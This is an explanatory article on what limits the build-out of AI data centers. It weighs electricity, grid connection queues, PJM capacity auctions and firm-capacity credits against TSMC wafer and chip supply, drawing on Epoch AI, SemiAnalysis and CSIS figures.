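# Bottlenecks in AI scaling: electricity, chips, steel and the railroad precedent

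## What an AI data center needs, and what makes one input the bottleneck

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that train artificial intelligence models and then run them for users. Companies are building more of them, mostly in the United States, and now order chips, turbines and transformers faster than manufacturers can easily deliver them. People who follow this construction closely disagree about what holds it back. Some say electricity, some say chips, and others think that money and the long wait for any large order matter more than either. The disagreement matters in practice because, if chips are short, a new power station will not produce any more AI, however cheap its electricity.

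The industry measures its data centers in gigawatts (GW) of electricity rather than in chips or floor space. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. New York State's peak demand is about 31 GW.

### Following one gigawatt

The chain starts with wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory makes many chips at once. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that collects and sells data on chip orders and data center construction. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, he counts the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Rubin, the AI chips that Nvidia planned to release late that year. Rubin needs about 55,000 wafers on the 3-nanometer process of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that Nvidia, Google and Amazon all rely on, plus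 6,000 on an older process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Printing the finest patterns on these wafers requires an EUV tool, a machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

An AI processor needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. A separate manufacturing step, called advanced packaging, joins the stacks and the processor into one unit. TSMC's main process for this is called CoWoS. Server makers then mount the finished units in racks with ordinary processors, network links and power supplies. A rack is about the size of a fridge and draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, roughly what a hundred American homes use on average. A gigawatt can power about 7,000 to 8,500 racks.

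The building can go up quickly, and Amazon has built one in eight months. Most of its complexity lies in getting electricity in and heat out. In the usual cooling arrangement, a liquid runs through metal plates in the racks and passes its heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). For electricity, the site needs transformers to lower the voltage and a connection to the public grid, which in the United States means joining a queue of projects waiting to be studied. Some developers skip the queue by generating power on the site, but both approaches require a power plant.

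### Counting the power and the money

Gigawatt figures for data centers can measure different things, and comparing them carelessly causes confusion. Patel counts critical IT power, the electricity that the servers themselves draw. Cooling also uses power, and some is lost in voltage conversion and transmission, so the supply has to exceed critical IT power by 20 to 30 percent. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a similar allowance, multiplying IT power by about 1.2 at peak for large operators such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for everyone else. Those multipliers cover only losses inside the facility.

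The power plants need a further margin. According to Patel, PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic, plans for roughly 20 percent more capacity than it expects to use and assumes turbines will deliver only about 90 percent of their rated output. If both allowances apply in full, one gigawatt of servers needs 1.6 to 1.7 GW of generating capacity.

A chip's rated power is less than half of what a data center needs to run it. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI estimated that a data center needs 1,700 watts for each one, including the servers, network and cooling. For newer hardware, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5. Its resulting estimate of 30 GW for the end of 2025 covers whole facilities and is equivalent to 23 to 25 GW of critical IT power. The estimate assumes that every chip sold is running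 at full power at the same time, so it overstates what the world's AI data centers actually consumed. Patel expected America alone to add about 20 GW of critical IT power during 2026.

Patel estimates that one gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion. Amazon's data center for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle has about 1.1 GW of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs, according to Epoch AI, or $32 billion per gigawatt. The difference is probably due partly to the chips, since Amazon designs its own and Patel was pricing Nvidia's. The power plant is a small part of either total. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, so even 1.6 GW would cost $2.4 billion, around 5 percent of Patel's total. Renting out the finished computing capacity brings in about $10 billion per gigawatt each year.

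Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Electricity demand grows more slowly than computing power because each generation of chips does more per watt. The computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and its electrical capacity has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Those rates imply that computing power per watt improves by a little over 40 percent a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate for the hardware.

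The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects how much electricity all data centers, AI or not, will consume in a year. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) projects that under governments' stated policies this will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI sites responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The 2025 figure was about 485 terawatt-hours, according to Enlit World's April 2026 article *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. The AI share of the increase averages about 44 GW worldwide over the year. Ostrovsky, extending the present trend, projects 100 GW by the end of the decade for AI data centers in the United States alone. The two projections are closer than they look, because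 data centers draw on average only about half their rated power. But the IEA also expects late grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to slow growth, which a simple extension of the trend leaves out.

### The smallest input sets the total

A binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the input whose shortage sets total output. If a gigawatt of AI computing always takes the same recipe of inputs, then

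output = the smallest of (input available ÷ input needed per unit of output),

taken over every input on the list. Agricultural chemists know this as Liebig's law of the minimum, after the observation that a crop grows only as far as its scarcest nutrient allows.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A country has 37.5 GW of electricity to spare for AI, and each gigawatt of critical IT power takes 1.25 GW of supply, so it has power for 30 GW. It has buildings for 26 GW. Its chip companies can get 1.21 million advanced wafers, which is enough to make chips for 22 GW at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. Output is 22 GW because chips are the smallest of the three limits. The table shows what happens when one input or another increases.

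| Change (invented numbers) | Power for | Buildings for | Chips for | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 GW | 26 GW | 22 GW | 22 GW |
| Power for 10 GW more | 40 GW | 26 GW | 22 GW | 22 GW |
| Chips for 3 GW more | 30 GW | 26 GW | 25 GW | 25 GW |
| Chips for 10 GW more | 30 GW | 26 GW | 32 GW | 26 GW |
| Chips and buildings for 10 GW more | 30 GW | 36 GW | 32 GW | 30 GW |

The extra power in the second row has no effect until there are enough chips and buildings to use the 30 GW that the country could already supply.

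Economists call the value of one more unit of an input its shadow price. At a rent of $10 billion per gigawatt a year, one more gigawatt of chips in the example is worth about $10 billion a year, less running costs, because the building and the electricity for it are already there and idle. The shadow price of power is zero, even though whoever signed for the unused electricity still has to pay for it. A high market price alone therefore does not identify a bottleneck, since an expensive input can be plentiful while a shortage of a very cheap one holds up the whole project. Shadow prices also hold only over a limited range. After 4 GW of new chips the buildings are full, and the next gigawatt of chips is worth nothing until somebody adds more buildings.

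The slowest-growing input isn't always the bottleneck, because it may have started with plenty to spare. A teaching calculator from Stanford nonetheless identifies the bottleneck by taking the smallest of several growth rates. Its defaults are 45 percent a year for chips, 28 for memory bandwidth, 35 for network links and 15 for energy, so its answer is energy. If chips in the invented country grow by 45 percent a year and power by 15, leaving buildings aside, then after one year it has chips for 32 GW and power for 34.5, and chips are still the limit. Electricity becomes the limit in the second year, when the country has chips for 46 GW and power for 40. The calculator's default for chips also looks much too low, given that the computing power of new chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Its notes describe it as a toy and list among its faults that it treats the inputs as independent and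 ignores geography.

A single national answer can mislead, because power and chips may be in different places or belong to different companies. Suppose one company has power for 10 GW and chips for 6, and another has power for 6 GW and chips for 10. Together they have enough of both for 16 GW, but they can run only 12 because the first is short of chips and the second is short of power. Something similar was happening in early 2026. By Patel's account, Google had too few of its own chips to fill its data centers because TSMC had sold out, while late data centers were holding up Oracle and CoreWeave, two companies that rent out computing capacity.

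The mix of inputs can also vary somewhat. A developer who cannot get the best gas turbine can burn more fuel in a less efficient engine, and a more efficient chip does more computation with the same electricity. Such substitutions ease a bottleneck but don't necessarily remove it.

When a scarce input can't be replaced with something else, it is often possible to get more of it by waiting. An input's lead time is the time from ordering it, or deciding on it, to having it in working use. Patel says a data center takes less than a year and a chip factory takes two to three years. Lead times for power vary widely. The most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

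Lead times determine how quickly supply grows when the price rises. Supply elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price, over a stated period. Suppose the price of some component rises by half (these numbers are invented too). In the first year its makers run an extra shift and produce 5 percent more, an elasticity of 0.1. Five years later they have finished new factories and produce twice as much as before the price rise, an elasticity of 2. A shortage therefore raises prices well before it raises output much, and the larger increase in output comes if the high price lasts and the makers believe that it will.

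The bottleneck in AI moves because the inputs have different lead times, so any claim about it needs a date. According to Patel, in the few years before 2026 it moved from advanced packaging to power and data centers, and then to the chips themselves, as suppliers of the simpler inputs caught up first.

### Epoch AI's forecast of 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI published the best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to AI as a whole. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI examined whether that could continue by estimating the largest run that would be technically feasible by 2030.

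Epoch AI examined four possible limits: power, chips, data and latency. Data is a possible limit because a larger model needs more text, images or video to learn from. Latency is one because the steps of a training run must happen in sequence and each takes some minimum time, so beyond a certain point adding more chips does not shorten the run. For each limit, Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030 from published expansion plans and industry forecasts, assumed that one company would get only part of it (10 to 40 percent for power and chips), and calculated the largest run that this share would support over two to nine months.

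| Limit | Estimated supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW, spread over many sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or their equivalent) | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | The minimum time per step | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP, about ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4, was likely feasible by the end of the decade. It said power would likely be the first limit, followed by chips. But its estimated ranges for the two mostly overlap, so they hardly support such a firm order.

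Epoch AI's power estimate started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips drawing 1,700 watts each, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. The estimate also had American data centers of all kinds growing from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to ordinary computing and 30 GW to AI. The leading company might hold a third of the AI capacity and put 80 percent of its share into a single run. That would supply 8 GW, a little more than the run would need.

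Two years on, the assumption about the growth of training runs has held up well. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP and is the largest run on Epoch AI's list. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would have produced almost exactly that figure. Reaching 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 would take another 400-fold increase, or about threefold a year.

Epoch AI's forecast of electricity for AI was far too low. It expected about 30 GW of American AI data centers in 2030, up from 3 GW in North America at the end of 2023. The world already had 30 GW at the end of 2025. If the American share of that matched the country's 72 percent share of computing power, the United States had more than 20 GW, and Patel's additions for 2026 would take it past the 2030 figure four years early. Epoch AI had called its growth rates "arguably conservative" because they were based on what utilities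 and analysts expected to happen rather than on what developers could do if they were willing to pay.

The assumption that one company would put a quarter of the country's AI capacity into a single training run has held up less well. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and AI companies use far more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Epoch AI's researchers have also changed their minds about which limits come first. In December 2025 four of them argued that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought, and Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, identify the supply of high-bandwidth memory as the limit on AI hardware production.

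Hardware is only part of what makes AI better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the recent growth in models' capabilities has come from algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to design and train them. Most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 1e26 operations to train, less than a fifth of Grok 4's total. A shortage of chips or power therefore slows AI by less than the missing gigawatts would suggest, but it still slows it, because researchers need computing power to find and test better methods. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Counting raw operations also understates what new hardware can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) compares chips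 by how well they run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own. By that measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the use of AI models was growing faster than the capacity to run them, and that a shortage of computing power was probably near.

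## The view that electricity is the bottleneck

The argument that electricity is the bottleneck starts with the cost of leaving chips idle. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates in Patrick McKenzie's interview *The AI energy bottleneck, with Tim Fist* that chips account for about 80 percent of an AI data center's lifetime cost. Owners therefore want their chips running day and night, and will pay well above the usual rate to get power sooner. But a gigawatt at one site is hard to buy on short notice at any price. Fist expected the largest training clusters to need at least 1 GW by 2027 and about 5 GW by 2030, and he doubted that existing power plants had enough spare capacity.

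In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It ranks chips as a secondary concern because, by its account, the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, could not get enough power for the chips they already had. CSIS says developers compete on "speed-to-power", or how quickly a site can get electricity. It reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market.

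### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts

*Build AI in America* (Anthropic, 2025) estimated that the United States would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity for AI by 2028. The estimate drew on outside forecasts, which ranged from 80 GW of critical IT power worldwide to 117 GW in total, and on the US share of the world's data center power use, which was almost half. Anthropic also estimated the need from the bottom up, starting with the 5 GW data center it expected to use for a single training run in 2028. A handful of companies doing the same would need 20 to 25 GW, and running the finished models would take at least as much again.

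The company said the country was not on track to supply this. A gigawatt-scale data center could take two years to build, so one due in 2028 needed its permits by 2026. Many of those permits took two years or more. Connecting a new power plant to the grid typically took four to six years. New transmission lines had taken more than ten years on average since 2005.

Demand has since grown faster than Anthropic estimated. The United States probably had more than 20 GW of AI data centers at the end of 2025, and Dylan Patel expected additions in 2026 that come to about 25 GW with cooling and losses. On those numbers, the country will pass 50 GW in 2027, a year early. Amazon's New Carlisle site has already reached Fist's 1 GW. This weakens the case that electricity was the binding constraint in 2025, since developers have evidently found a great deal of it, partly by generating their own. However,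 the figure for the end of 2025 is based on chips sold rather than chips switched on, so some of them may have been waiting for power.

### Energy, firm capacity and connection

People who say that AI is short of electricity can mean at least three things, and they often run them together.

The weakest version of this view is that there is a shortage of energy, meaning that power plants could not generate enough electricity over a whole year. Chris Gillett rejects it in *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), an article in the magazine Works in Progress, although he also considers electricity the main bottleneck. Engineers build grids for peaks that last a few hours a year, and much of the equipment sits idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42 percent of the capacity on ERCOT, the grid that supplies most of Texas, went unused half the time. Fuel is not scarce either. CSIS describes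 American natural gas as abundant and close to its cheapest ever.

A shortage of firm capacity is more serious. Firm capacity is the generating capacity a grid operator counts on when demand peaks, such as on a freezing morning when everyone's heating is on. A country can have plenty of energy over the year and still fall short in those hours, which is the core of CSIS's argument.

Gillett thinks the country has, or could soon have, the power plants it needs, but that grid operators take too long to connect these plants and the data centers that would use their power.

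The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A solar farm adds a lot of energy but very little firm capacity. A gas plant adds both, but it can't deliver more power to a data center if the transmission line between them is already full.

### How a project gets connected

A developer asks to connect a power plant or a large load, such as a data center, at a particular place on the grid. Power plants and loads wait in separate queues but go through similar steps. The first step is a system impact study, in which engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines or transformers that would overload. They then send the developer an estimate of what the upgrades would cost.

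The developer can accept the cost or withdraw. Almost 40 percent of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point. If the developer stays, the operator works out how to make the physical connection and quotes a price for that too. The developer then signs an interconnection agreement, and the utility begins to build the upgrades.

Withdrawals also cause problems for projects later in the queue. When a study finds that a project needs a new line, engineers add that line to the model they use to study the projects behind it. If the project drops out, nobody builds the line, and the later studies may be wrong. In an extreme case Gillett describes, a restudy raised the upgrade bill for a 242-megawatt wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million when the wind farm was already running.

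The median power plant waited less than 20 months to connect in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement alone was 34 months. These waits affect data centers indirectly, by delaying the plants that would supply them, whereas CSIS's seven years is the wait for data centers themselves in Northern Virginia.

More recent evidence suggests the studies are getting faster. In its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), the grid operator PJM says it will process new requests from power plants in one to two years. It now studies projects in clusters, which reduces restudies, and gives priority to those that are ready to build. Projects totaling about 57 GW have completed their studies and have a signed agreement or an offer of one.

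PJM therefore argues that the bottleneck has moved from its queue to the steps that follow it. Since 2020, developers have cancelled signed agreements for about 24 GW of projects, more than half of it gas. Permits account for 29 percent of the construction schedule changes PJM has recorded since 2023. Turbines and transformers now take years to arrive.

PJM has an interest in this account because critics have long blamed its queue. Its own report partly supports those critics. A plant ready to open by June 2027 had probably entered the queue between 2015 and 2021, under the old, slower process, so past delays still limit the available supply. Gillett says PJM's auction of firm capacity for 2025/26, which cost $14.7 billion, would have cost 63 percent less if even 30 percent of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more had been connected.

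### Requests that will never become data centers

The length of the queue for grid connections is a poor guide to demand. Connection studies cost developers little, so some apply before they have a customer, and some apply in several places for a single project. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests made since 2000. In October 2025, data center requests to ERCOT totaled 143.5 GW, while the record peak demand from all its customers was 85.9 GW.

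If 72 percent of those data centers were also withdrawn, about 40 GW would remain, still close to half of the Texas record. This estimate is rough because the withdrawal rate covers all kinds of projects over 25 years. Data center developers in 2025 may have been more serious than the average applicant, or much less so.

Speculative requests from developers weaken the case for electricity as the bottleneck by making long-range demand forecasts doubtful, including PJM's estimate that data center demand in its region could grow by 70 GW by 2038, to the extent that the forecasts rely on what developers say they will build. But these requests also strengthen the case, because real projects have to wait while engineers study the speculative ones ahead of them. Long waits encourage developers to file more speculative requests, which makes the waits longer.

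### How much firm capacity a power plant provides

Grid operators give each type of plant a credit, the percentage of its rated output that counts as firm capacity. PJM calls this effective load carrying capability (ELCC) and calculates it by simulation. It starts with a model of the grid that runs short of power on about one day in ten years. It adds a small amount of one technology and measures how much less demand goes unmet. Then it repeats the test with an imaginary plant that never fails:

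credit = (reduction in unmet demand from the real plant) ÷ (reduction from the same amount of perfect capacity).

PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29* gives the credits for the next fifteen years. Those after 2029/30 are only indicative.

| Technology | 2028/29 | 2030/31 | 2036/37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Gas, combined cycle (the most efficient type) | 78% | 73% | 74% |
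| Battery that lasts eight hours | 71% | 56% | 39% |
| Battery that lasts four hours | 59% | 42% | 22% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 40% | 28% |
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 10% | 8% | 8% |

Gas plants get less than full credit because equipment and fuel supplies fail in winter storms. Solar loses credit because all the panels in a region produce power at about the same time. The first panels help on hot afternoons, but with enough of them, the hours when shortages are most likely move to the evening, when another solar farm contributes nothing. In PJM the risk of a shortage is now greatest in winter, often around dawn, so solar's credit is already very low and can't fall much further.

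Batteries lose credit because they run out. Suppose that on its worst evenings a grid is 1 GW short for four hours (these numbers are invented). A gigawatt of four-hour batteries fills the gap and deserves nearly full credit. The remaining danger is a cold spell that leaves the grid short for eight hours at a stretch, and the next gigawatt of the same batteries can cover only half of that time. When the cold lasts for days, according to PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026), the batteries are empty by the end of the first day and can't recharge overnight because demand stays too high.

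CSIS argues that the United States is short of power, even though it keeps building plants, because the new plants provide less firm capacity per gigawatt than the ones they replace. The rated capacity of American plants grew by 172 GW between 2010 and the time of its analysis, but utilities were closing coal plants, which get a high capacity credit, and adding wind and solar. After adjusting for this with PJM's credits, CSIS found that firm capacity had stayed flat and may have fallen. This caused little concern while demand was also flat. At the 2028/29 credits, one gigawatt of firm capacity takes 1.3 GW of combined-cycle gas, 1.7 GW of four-hour batteries or 10 GW of solar. By 2036/37, it would take about 4.5 GW of the batteries.

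The same adjustment applies to Anthropic's comparison with China, which added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. That was a record year for Chinese solar and wind, so the 400 GW of rated capacity represents much less firm capacity.

### PJM's missed targets

A grid operator's headroom is what it has left for new customers:

headroom = credited supply − peak demand − required reserves.

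PJM is a good place to work this out because it buys firm capacity in a public auction. Plant owners promise to be available for a future year starting in June, and all the winners receive the same price.

For 2027/28, PJM's figures imply a forecast peak of 164.6 GW. PJM wants rated capacity 20 percent above that peak, or 197.5 GW. It credits its power plants with an average of about 77 percent of their rated capacity, so the 197.5 GW counts as 152.4 GW of credited capacity. PJM then subtracts 0.1 GW for customers who have agreed to cut their use when prices rise, which leaves 152.3 GW.

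PJM bought 134,478 MW in the auction, held in December 2025. Utilities that arrange their own supply outside the auction committed another 11,299 MW. The total was 6,517 MW short of PJM's requirement, and the reserve margin in the auction was 14.4 percent instead of 20. This was the first time PJM had missed its requirement since it created the auction in 2007. The next auction, in July 2026, went no better, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

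| | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Credited capacity required | 152.3 GW | 156.0 GW |
| Bought in the auction | 134.5 GW | 138.3 GW |
| Committed outside the auction | 11.3 GW | 10.9 GW |
| Shortfall | 6.5 GW | 6.8 GW |
| Reserve margin in the auction (target 20%) | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| New and expanded power plants | 0.8 GW | 0.5 GW |
| Price per megawatt per day | $333.44 | $325.00 |

The supply bought in the auction seems to have grown by nearly 4 GW, but most of that came from PJM crediting existing plants with more capacity and from owners offering plants they had previously held back. The higher credits also raised the capacity requirement.

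Both auctions ended at a price cap, but a higher price would probably have done little to fill the gap in the second. PJM reran that auction without the cap, using the same offers. The price rose by 71 percent across most of the region and the total bill by $13.3 billion, but supply rose by only 77 MW, about a twentieth of one percent. Owners might have made different offers without the cap. Still, PJM held the auction only 23 months before the year it covered, and a developer without a gas turbine already on order could not have built a plant in that time.

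The price had already risen many times over from $28.92 for 2024/25. Ethan Howland reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) that PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers. AI companies can easily afford such prices. At $333 per megawatt per day, a gigawatt of firm capacity costs about $120 million a year, while the computing it supports rents for about $10 billion.

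The practical effect of missing the target is less clear. PJM points out that it may still be able to supply everyone, but with smaller reserves and a higher risk of blackouts. A 5 percent shortage of wafers cuts a chip company's output by 5 percent, but a grid operator that misses its target by 5 percent can keep connecting data centers and risk running short of power in a cold winter. A shortage of firm capacity limits AI only if someone refuses to connect new data centers or makes them switch off when power is short.

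The reserve target is also disputed. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, analysts at Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, rebuilt PJM's reserve model and argue in *Full of Cold Air* (2026) that errors in the original cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. If PJM has been asking for more reserve capacity than it needs, the real shortage is smaller than the official one.

### The forecast for the whole country

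SemiAnalysis has also estimated headroom for the whole United States. In *US Grid Constraints* (2026), Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues predict that headroom will turn negative by 2027, meaning that the country will have less firm capacity than it needs to cover peak demand and required reserves.

They track 40,000 generating units and estimate when each new plant will open, partly from satellite images of construction sites. For each region, they apply their own estimates of firm capacity credit, then subtract peak demand and required reserves. The result is about 15 GW of new firm capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. Solar and batteries each add more than 20 GW a year in rated capacity, but little of it counts as firm. New gas plants stay below 10 GW a year in 2026 and 2027. SemiAnalysis expects 21 GW of new data centers in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030,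 and factories and households will also want some of the new firm capacity.

The supply forecast for the next year or two is probably more reliable, because a large gas plant due in 2027 should already be visible in satellite images. The demand forecast for 2030 is much more speculative. SemiAnalysis sells the models behind both forecasts and promotes them heavily in the article.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call generation a major bottleneck for data centers that depend on the grid, but they do not conclude that AI will run out of power. They expect well over half of new data centers from 2028 onward to generate power on site. Dylan Patel, a co-author, had named chips as the main bottleneck three months earlier. The two positions are compatible if developers can bypass the grid fast enough.

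### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, to consider new rules for connecting large loads. The Department of Energy wanted a single national rule, but in June 2026 FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing procedures or change them. The orders apply to loads above 50 megawatts that connect to high-voltage lines, according to Wilson and Li's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026). The American Action Forum, a think tank, estimated that a national rule would probably have taken two to five years.

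The operators replied in November. PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, as Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other operators focused on customers that can cut their demand or bring their own generating capacity.

Texas runs its own grid, mostly outside FERC's authority. Its grid operator, ERCOT, has replaced one-by-one studies of large loads with a batch process called Batch Zero, whose rules took effect in July 2026. Each load gets a limit on how much it may draw from the grid. A 1,000-megawatt data center might be limited to 100 megawatts and generate the rest itself. Another might connect at full size on condition that ERCOT can turn it down when lines are overloaded. The limits allow more of a data center to start before the utility has finished the upgrades, though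 ERCOT does not present them as a faster way to connect.

Gillett wants operators to go further and auction places in a fast-track queue, so that the most valuable projects move first and speculative ones drop out. He would also let power plants connect before their upgrades are finished if they agree to shut down when the grid is congested. ERCOT does this by default, which helps explain why its queue moves faster than the others. But Gillett acknowledges that plants connected this way add energy, which the country is not short of, without making the grid more reliable at peak hours.

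Connecting data centers faster also uses up spare grid capacity faster unless new power plants keep pace. To address this, PJM proposed to cut off large loads during shortages if they had no new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

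PJM has had more success with measures to add supply. In June FERC approved a fast track for studying selected power plants in about ten months, and in August PJM asked for permission to hold a special auction to fill the shortfall, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026). A developer whose new gas plant gets through either process still has to wait for the turbine and the transformer, which PJM estimates now take three to four years to arrive.

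## The view that chips are the bottleneck

Patel accepts that turbines and grid connections are slow, but he thinks advanced chips are slower and much harder to replace with something else. In March 2026 he predicted that by 2028 or 2029 the supply of ASML's EUV tools would limit how much AI computing the world could add in a year.

His company, SemiAnalysis, does well when people worry about shortages. It gets about 60 percent of its revenue from companies in the industry and 40 percent from hedge funds, which want to know which supplier will run short next. The *Datacenter Industry Model* it sells them tracks more than 5,000 data centers through property records, power use and satellite images. The company's interest in shortages is a reason for some caution about his forecasts, but many of his clients buy or sell chips themselves and could catch a bad number. He says most of them tell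 him his numbers are too high.

### From packaging to power and back to chips

In 2023 the shortage was in advanced packaging. TSMC's CoWoS lines could handle only 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI collected. Packaging is simpler than chipmaking, and two years later the lines could handle 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month.

As early as March 2024, *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) described AI as limited by data centers rather than chips. The chips for a training run generally had to sit close together, and there was too little data center space for that. Power and buildings remained the main worry through 2025.

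*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published the day before Patel's interview, said that chips were the bottleneck again. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometer process at about the same time, along with many of the ordinary processors and network chips that go in the same racks. TSMC was not ready for this demand, since its capital spending had not passed its previous peak until 2025 and it had run out of cleanroom, the dust-free factory floor where the machines stand. Packaging was still in short supply, but TSMC saw no point in building packaging lines for wafers it couldn't make, and other companies could do some of the packaging.

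AI chip production had grown so fast partly by taking over factory capacity that used to serve phones and personal computers. Patel thinks there is almost none of this capacity left to take, since Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. But Chiam and colleagues at his firm estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, which suggests that some was still left. Diverting more capacity from phones would add little, however. Phone makers were due to receive 437,000 of these wafers in 2026, and a quarter of them would yield about 700,000 Rubin chips, or 2 GW at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt.

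TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, largely agrees with Patel. In November 2025 he said the company's advanced capacity was about three times short of demand (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Two months later he told investors that he had asked a large buyer about power. The buyer replied that cloud companies had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", according to the newsletter Stratechery. This contradicts CSIS, which found that the hyperscalers couldn't power the chips they already had. But Wei's evidence is secondhand, and a buyer that wants more wafers has a strong incentive to tell TSMC that nothing else is holding it back.

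Data center construction also provides some evidence for this view. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that its forecast of the capacity North American hyperscalers would have in their own buildings by the end of the year had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. Its forecast for buildings that hyperscalers and others rent had changed by less than 5 percent. If power had been getting scarcer during those months, more of these sites should have fallen behind schedule.

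### How Nvidia got most of the wafers

TSMC has not raised its prices to match demand, so it has to ration wafers another way. By Patel's account, it mainly favored the customers who committed first. Nvidia placed orders that it could not cancel or return, perhaps with deposits, well before Google or Amazon saw how many chips they would need. TSMC also wanted to know whether its customers could get the memory and circuit boards to go with the wafers, and Nvidia had already secured them.

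Google was late to realize how many chips it would need. In the third quarter of 2025 it raised its orders with TSMC several times within six weeks, and had to explain the sudden increase. Much of it was for Anthropic, which had agreed to buy about a million of Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs. Google asked for more after its Gemini 3 model and its image generator brought in many new users. TSMC said it was sold out. It could perhaps find another 5 to 10 percent for 2026, but anything larger would have to wait until 2027. Google ended up filling some of its data centers with Nvidia's chips, although its own would have suited it better.

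Patel calls this a narrative he pieced together from wafer orders and data center contracts, so his account of who realized what, and when, is partly guesswork. But it fits the outcome, since by SemiAnalysis's numbers Nvidia will have around 70 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity in 2027. If AI as a whole gets 86 percent, about 16 percent is left for Google, Amazon, AMD and everyone else who designs AI chips.

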